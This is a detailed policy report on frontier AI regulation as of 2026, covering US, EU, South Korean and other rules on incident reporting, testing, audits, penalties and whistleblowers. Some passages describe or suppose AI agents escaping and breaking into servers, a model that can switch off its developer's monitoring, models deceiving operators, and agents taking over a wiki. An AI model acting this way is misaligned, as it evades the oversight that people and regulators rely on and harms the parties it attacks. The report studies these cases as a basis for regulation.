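In September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement created no duty for developers. The channel could help if an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese servers, because Beijing might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But if the developer hasn't noticed the escape or has chosen not to report it, Washington may have nothing to tell Beijing.

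### What binds a developer now

Some general laws require disclosure or punish dishonesty. Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it usually wouldn't apply when the company's model attacks somebody else. Even a breach of the company's own systems may not be material for a company the size of Google.

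The FTC can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. Prosecutors could also use fraud and computer crime laws if a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its model to commit a crime. Federal laws on personal data require notices after some breaches, but only in certain industries, such as healthcare and finance.

Suppose a developer discovers during testing that its model can switch off the company's monitoring. If no outsider is affected, the developer can probably keep this secret without breaking federal law. But if it then advertises its monitoring as reliable, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The FTC might be able to enforce part of the accord in the same way, if a company falsely tells customers that it has hired an auditor.

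| Federal measure | Legal authority behind it | Must developers comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of cybersecurity incidents | Securities law | Yes, if listed and the incident is material |
| Ban on deceptive claims about safety | Consumer protection law | Yes |
| June directive on access to Mythos and Fable | Export control law | Yes, for the models it names |
| Early access under the June order | Instruction to agencies | No |
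| CAISI testing | Agreement with each company | Only companies that agree to it |
| September accord | None beyond the signatures | No |
| Task force's demand for disclosure | None of its own | No |
| October incident practices | Agencies' power to publish guidance | No |

### Can the White House override the states?

The administration has opposed state AI laws more consistently than it has pursued federal rules. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan proposed giving less AI funding to states with burdensome rules. An order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones.

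The order couldn't cancel those laws by itself. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", a conflicting state law, but it has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue California, but the department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 violates existing law, for example by placing too great a burden on trade between states. Cutting a state's funding puts pressure on it but leaves its law in place, and agencies can attach only the funding conditions that Congress allows.

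The Action Plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. A commission rule could override state law, but only within the commission's powers over communications, which seem unlikely to cover a developer's in-house testing of a model for biological weapons risks.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws. This is only a proposal, so SB 53 remains in force and developers still have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January.

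### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. The bill would create a federal reporting duty, which developers do not currently have. They would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones.

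The bill's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours. Its coverage of dangerous capabilities could matter more than the deadline, because a developer might have to report an alarming test result before any incident occurred. But the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and, in consultation with developers, set the reporting thresholds. If the department set them as high as California's, the federal law would miss the same incidents that California's does.

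Senators have discussed a broader "duty of care" that would require developers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In one version, the commerce secretary could ask for the evidence. A duty of care would go beyond the state laws, which mostly require a company to follow its own plan. Neither proposal has become law.

### How California would accept a federal rule

SB 53 lets California accept a substantially equivalent federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. The standard can come from a law, regulation or guidance document, as long as that document is meant to address catastrophic risk.

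Guidance documents qualify, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding in California on any developer that chose it. The October practices define an incident more broadly than SB 53 does, but California would also have to be satisfied with the deadlines and what developers must report. Moran's bill would easily meet California's deadline, but whether it met the other requirements would depend on the Commerce Department's thresholds.

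This arrangement differs from pre-emption because California decides whether the federal standard is good enough, and must withdraw its acceptance if the standard no longer qualifies. The provision also covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports.

### One national rule or several state ones?

Separate state rules look wasteful because a frontier model is the same product in every state. After a single theft of model weights, a developer might have to notify three states and meet two different deadlines. Michigan and Massachusetts are also considering bills. The federal government can also judge some of the risks better than states can, because the NSA knows more about foreign hackers than any state emergency office does.

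The burden of these differences is easy to exaggerate, though. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including six state bills, and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly satisfy the others. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for the hundreds of AI bills that states have introduced on other subjects, and a pre-emption law could override those without touching the frontier laws.

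CSIS also argues that the states are testing ideas for Congress. For example, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has revived the shutdown requirement from California's vetoed bill. New York's legislators proposed compulsory outside evaluation and then removed it, California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and Illinois kept it.

So far, the state laws are evidence of what legislatures will pass, but not of what makes models safer. Three states use the same definition of an incident, so they are testing only one. Congress could learn more from Illinois's audits, because no other state has them, but they don't begin until 2028. A pre-emption law passed in 2027 could stop the audits before they start.

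If Congress overrode the state laws before passing a replacement, a developer that lost control of a model would have no AI-specific duty to tell any American authority. A federal law that replaced the state duties with equivalent ones would save developers some paperwork and could close the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

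## What do other countries require?

Outside the EU, China and the United States, governments have published a great deal about general-purpose AI, but little of it is compulsory. South Korea is the main exception. Its law places safety duties on developers of the largest models, although by published estimates no Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026. In most other countries, the binding rules apply to the people and organisations that use AI.

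### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed comparison is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from the UK and Japan to Kenya and Peru. No company based in any of them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France qualifies because Mistral AI, its best-known developer, is below that threshold.

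Five researchers read the original texts of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and separately coded each provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who has the duty, how firmly it is worded, and whether the document is legally binding, so a "must" in a guideline doesn't count as law.

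They also entered a "confirmed absence" when a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing on a subject. Most trackers of AI law list only the rules that exist, so their readers can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody checked.

The researchers found 382 provisions, 85 of them (22%) in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Incident reporting has the largest gaps, with 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences (some countries have several). Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law applies directly in France and Germany.

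Many existing reporting duties would be hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers AI used by Brazil's courts.

Rules on testing are more common but just as weak. Only six of 136 provisions are binding, and most let organisations check themselves. They typically name a kind of test without specifying the result needed to pass. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally binds a model's developer to evaluate it, though this needs some qualification for South Korea.

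The study records what documents require, not whether anyone obeys them. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They excluded defence and national security, and their data stop at 30 July 2026. An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records. The researchers then checked these, though no one on the team was proficient in Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well.

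The number of provisions is also a poor guide to their strength. South Korea's 16 provisions include binding duties on model developers, while the UK's 44 include none.

### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier AI began more than five months after the EU's and three weeks after California's. Officials nevertheless called them a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

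South Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US state laws. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria. Schwab and colleagues read the rules as requiring a model to meet all three conditions. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would count as carrying systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean rules. The 500-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26, would meet the compute threshold, but its developer could argue that it did not meet one of the other conditions.

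Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act mainly requires a covered developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, according to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The developer then submits the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (Future of Privacy Forum, *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table*, 2025). These duties fall on the company that trained the model, though one that modifies it can become responsible in some cases (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

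The details are still unsettled. The ministry issued guidelines on identifying foreseeable risks and monitoring them continuously on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. But the formal notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties was still a draft on 24 August, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the Act.

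The Act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. If a foreign developer's agents broke into a Korean company's servers, the Act would require the developer to have a system for handling the accident, but wouldn't clearly require it to tell the government. The closest thing to a reporting duty is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask financial companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the wider system has occurred or may occur. That would include some near misses, which alone don't trigger a reporting requirement in the EU or California. But the guidelines don't apply to the companies that train the models.

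### Labels, representatives and fines in South Korea

Much more of the Korean law concerns the use of AI. It lists "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending, medical devices, energy supply and student assessment, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Operators of these systems need a plan for protecting users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They only have to "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights.

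Companies offering generative or high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance. Under the ministry's guidance, how generated content should be labeled depends on whether it leaves the service. A chatbot or game can use a logo or an on-screen notice. A realistic video that users can download needs a clearer label, because people who see it elsewhere won't have seen the notice.

A foreign company with no office in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative. It must do so if it meets any one of three tests:

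- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

The representative's tasks include submitting the results of a developer's safety measures, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The second threshold is low enough to include a medium-sized software company that has never trained a large model.

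The penalties are small. As enacted, the Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the first revenue test. The ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, so developers are already legally bound. However, it is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as a death.

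### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation duty on developers in their detailed findings, which is inconsistent with the conclusion in their abstract.

The abstract seems more accurate. The Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which sounds like help for companies rather than an order to them. *Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, confirms that providers of high-impact AI are only expected to "endeavour" to have their systems inspected and certified.

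Article 32 is compulsory, but the study classes it as a rule on risk assessment rather than testing. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer can't say much about whether its model could help with a cyberattack unless somebody tests the model's hacking ability. South Korea requires developers to assess risks, which probably involves some testing, but it lets them choose the tests and doesn't require an outside evaluator.

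### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with the government's AI policies. The government can look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no fines. Schwab and colleagues include no Japanese statute in their data, apparently because the Act covers AI in general rather than general-purpose models specifically.

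Guidance may carry more weight in Japan than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Government purchasing adds commercial pressure. Under a June 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government must complete check sheets on testing, and the system must pass a check before release and again after any major model update.

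One interview isn't much evidence. The pressure also works best on companies that want something from the Japanese government, and a foreign developer that sells subscriptions to consumers has less reason to worry about losing a public contract. Japan's two provisions on incident reports come from the purchasing rules too, so they cover public bodies and their suppliers but not developers in general.

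### Voluntary testing in the UK

No UK law requires developers to submit their models for government testing, although the country has one of the world's most experienced public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, measures how much they help people with harmful tasks, and tries to defeat their safeguards. But it has no statutory mandate, so companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can't make them fix or delay a model that does badly in its tests.

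This arrangement gave the government access to unreleased models without waiting for Parliament, but a company can refuse access when the results are likely to be most embarrassing. Canada also relies on a public institute and voluntary participation. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers haven't signed it. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up some kind of evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

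The UK's binding AI provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of them applies to a company simply because it develops a general-purpose model. The UK's only measure on incidents is a non-binding template, which recommends that developers have reporting procedures but not that they report any incidents.

A British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We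 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The G20 includes both the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so a G20 agreement could achieve more than a British statute alone. But the G20 cannot legislate, so its members would have to turn the principles into domestic law. If the UK had passed a bill first, it would have had an example to show other governments and a legal basis for the disclosures it wants from them.

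### Brazil, India and Singapore

Brazil has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the study except the EU, but they cover particular activities. A 2025 resolution on AI in the courts requires impact assessments and audits, and courts must report adverse events caused by generative AI within 72 hours. New York has the same deadline, but in Brazil the report stays within the judiciary. A 2026 resolution regulates those who distribute synthetic material in election campaigns.

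A general AI bill introduced in 2023 would go much further and require providers to assess risks and report incidents. It had not passed by the end of July 2026. If it does pass, sectoral authorities will still have to set the deadline for reporting incidents.

India changed its rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, in February 2026. If AI-generated material involves an offence that another law requires people to report, the platform must report it. A platform that fails to act can lose its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what its users post. For most platforms, that is a far more serious threat than a Korean fine. But the rule sets no deadline for the report and doesn't apply to the company that trained the model.

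India also uses an older cybersecurity channel. Organisations must report AI-assisted exploitation of software to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours. For AI incidents more broadly, the government's 2025 guidelines propose a national database where people could report without fear of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately left out penalties. Supporters of safe harbours propose the same protection for frontier developers that report incidents, but reporting to India's database would be voluntary.

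Singapore has focused on practical, voluntary tools. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks that testers should try, and a 2026 "starter kit" explains how to test applications built on language models. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but doesn't set that level.

| Country | Binding safety duties on model developers | Main approach to testing | Reporting of AI incidents |
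|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, for the largest models | Developers assess their own models | Voluntary, for financial companies |
| Japan | None | Checks on systems sold to the government | Within government and its supply chain |
| United Kingdom | None | Public institute, by agreement with developers | No duty to report |
| Brazil | None in force | Audits of AI used in courts | 72 hours, in the courts |
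| India | None | Published guidance | Platforms, for certain offences; six hours for some cyber incidents |
| Singapore | None | Published tools | Recommended, without a defined threshold |

### Why most countries regulate use

Across the twenty jurisdictions, 90 prohibitions concern what people do with AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 forbid a particular harmful result. Much of this pattern comes from the institutions governments already had. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role.

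A central bank already supervises every bank in its country. The guidance on AI that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued in February 2026 created no new legal duty, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The central bank does not supervise a developer in San Francisco. Existing laws also tend to forbid the underlying conduct. Fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, so legislators may need only a small amendment.

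Rules on how businesses use AI can work quickly. In Chile, where a general AI bill has stalled, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves, according to an expert the researchers interviewed.

One drawback of applying existing rules to AI is that they require reports only of the events they were written to cover. Financial regulators receive reports of suspicious transactions, and privacy regulators receive reports of data breaches. If a model deceives its operator without causing either, nobody may have to report it. Rules on the use of AI also don't cover harm from models that nobody in the country is using. For example, when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, there was no German deployer to hold responsible.

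### Could they regulate models instead?

Schwab and colleagues write that a jurisdiction without a frontier developer "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". It has to govern models built elsewhere, by companies it can't license or tax. They discuss the policy writer Anton Leicht, who concludes that such countries should focus on how people deploy AI. He thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even for the EU, and that international agreements can't bind a US government that sees AI development as a matter of sovereignty.

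The claim is too strong as a statement about what the law can do. The EU, one of the twenty jurisdictions, imposes the most detailed duties on developers anywhere. South Korea's duties currently apply only to foreign companies, if the estimates of training compute are right. Both make compliance a condition of serving their markets, as countries do with imported cars and medicines. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would do something similar.

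Small countries' lack of bargaining power is a more convincing obstacle. A developer will put up with a lot of paperwork to keep its European customers, but might leave a small market, which would then lose the model's benefits. However, the burden on a developer depends on what a country asks for. Christoph, an analyst quoted in the study, points out that companies can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents. A small country that asked for the safety documents a developer had already written for California or the EU would give the developer no good reason to leave. Demanding changes to the model itself would be much riskier.

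Some governments could do more but prefer not to. The Canadian expert attributed Canada's reluctance to pass a general AI law to its priority on commercialising the technology. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own, and experts who reviewed the study's findings said this is because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since Swiss users mostly get the same models as users in neighbouring countries. But the Swiss authorities have no right to see the Model Reports and no say in which risks the AI Office investigates first.

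Market access gives a country no leverage over a developer that has never offered its products there, or over a model that is still in testing and may never go on sale. In those cases, the country depends on the developer's home government or on an international agreement which that government has accepted.

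## Who checks compliance, and what are the penalties?

Outside China, the EU has the strongest powers to enforce its rules on developers. Its AI Office can examine a model directly, order it off the European market and fine the developer a share of its worldwide revenue. US state attorneys general can sue for much smaller sums, and Illinois will also require large developers to hire auditors.

### The AI Office's powers

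The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the European Commission's online FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these don't settle a concern, the Office can use the formal powers it gained on 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Office can demand documents and information. It can run its own evaluation of a model if that information is insufficient, or if the AI Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as competition authorities often do to close cases.

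Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for as much access to evaluate a model as the developer's own employees have, including the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see which tests they ran and prepare its next model for them.

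The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must first consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and look at any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone with such a contract would probably rule out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since they learned by working with developers.

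If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must base them on an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Suppose the AI Office doubts the earlier company's claim that its model can solve only seven-hour hacking challenges. It could ask for the test transcripts, run its own tests on the version without safeguards, and block the release if the model proved far more capable.

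### The EU fine

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

Refusing to cooperate is a separate ground for a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act, which governs fines on developers of general-purpose models, applies the 3% limit to a developer that ignores a formal request, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model, even if the model is safe. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that seems to come from Article 99, which deals with misleading national authorities.

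Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It normally has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose the fine. Investigative steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years overall, not counting time spent in court. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

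### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name them.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

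- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

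The EU's AI Office titled its first requests to AI companies "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thinks they were less simple than the title suggests. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, then fine the company for ignoring the second one. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents.

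Some critics want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories ask the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

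The complaint about speed looks premature. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined no platform in the first year. The complaint about verification is stronger, because the developer answers a request for information with another statement, which the Commission can test only by examining the model or the company's records.

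### Who has signed the Code, and does it help them?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole EU Code of Practice, while xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused.

Signing the EU's code of practice mainly makes compliance easier to prove, and may reduce a fine. The AI Office can still use all its powers against companies that sign. Christoph argues that if the Office visibly treats signatories and other developers differently, more companies will have a reason to sign.

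Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She didn't say that these were signatories, but the remark suggests that cooperative companies face fewer formal demands. That saves both sides effort, but because most of the leading developers have signed, the Office could end up using its formal powers mainly on companies whose models matter less.

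### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding another 38 to monitor AI companies. These figures may partly overlap.

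If the first figure is right, the safety unit had little more than one person for each company the Office questioned in August. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit. The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel can help, but they are advisers rather than full-time inspectors.

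### Enforcement in the three states

In California, only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. A large frontier developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework.

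SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to test a model or withdraw it from sale. If the Attorney General wants a court to make a company change how it works, he has to rely on other laws, as he did when he sued OpenAI in November.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act and enforces some of its provisions against large developers, while the Attorney General enforces others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), as the new office is called, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

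On 10 November, DIGIT opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). A week later, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

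New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The state can therefore fill in details more easily than California, where most changes would need a new bill. Governor Hochul has suggested that New York could require an AI "kill switch", though such a demanding rule might well face a legal challenge.

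New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois has the same limits. Its Attorney General brings the cases, and private citizens can't sue under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

### What can an audit establish?

Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

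The auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so the competitor described earlier, which set its limit at 40-hour hacking challenges, could easily pass. The auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests, that the model reached only seven hours, and that the right manager approved the release, but would not assess whether 40 hours is a sensible limit.

Vague frameworks are also hard to audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical promise: "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a breach, because a company keeps this promise whether or not it consults anyone.

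Compliance checks vary in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. Each level requires more access than the one below it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and some internal information | Differences between written policy and practice; abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
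| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models in full, and any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception; weaknesses unknown to the whole industry |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Little of significance, if the methods work |

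At level 1, an auditor might spend three weeks and report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced. It said in January that level 1 was already achievable, that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 still needed research and might be possible in 2027.

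Illinois doesn't use this scale, but its audit would need something like level 2 to be very useful. The audit is supposed to find out whether staff follow the written policy in practice, and a level 1 auditor, who mostly accepts what the company says, can't tell. The auditor's access to unredacted documents will help, but interviews and repeated tests would help more.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own promises. They also want audits to cover models that a company uses only in-house. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from such a system. Their enthusiasm therefore warrants some caution, though they also know better than most what a short test with limited access can miss.

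California has no audit requirement. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

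California's Attorney General can subpoena more than the documents SB 53 requires, but usually needs a reason to open an investigation first. The system therefore already relies on trusting what developers report, but most of the means of verifying it have yet to be built.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Industry groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature, saying there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

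The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start leaves time to prepare and that the requirement will create demand for auditors. It also points out that an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without an agreed standard of safety. This is a good answer for Illinois's narrow audit, but it wouldn't work for an audit of whether a framework is adequate, since experts still disagree about what to measure. The center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what a proper audit involves.

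Cost is a weaker objection, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must pay. Even a $5 million audit would be 1% of revenue for the smallest covered developer and a much smaller share for a large one. Security is the more serious burden, because an auditor with access to weights and test results is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, as firms already do with potential buyers and security testers.

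The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent, because the developer chooses and pays them, and they may hope to be rehired the next year. Illinois requires checks for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They recommend a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on developers.

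Waiting periods before auditors can work for the developers they inspect would be hard to set in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. A rule strict enough to stop auditors from inspecting their future employers could leave too few qualified people.

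Annual audits can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They recommend automatic monitoring between audits and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Illinois's yearly report will be more useful for checking matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, than for judging the safety of the newest model.

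### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a breach long before an auditor or regulator does, but protection for those who report it varies considerably.

California protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform its directors every quarter. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

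Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, and lets employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. California's SB 53 already requires an internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois one as an advance on California. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous practices, but it doesn't require AI companies to set up a reporting channel.

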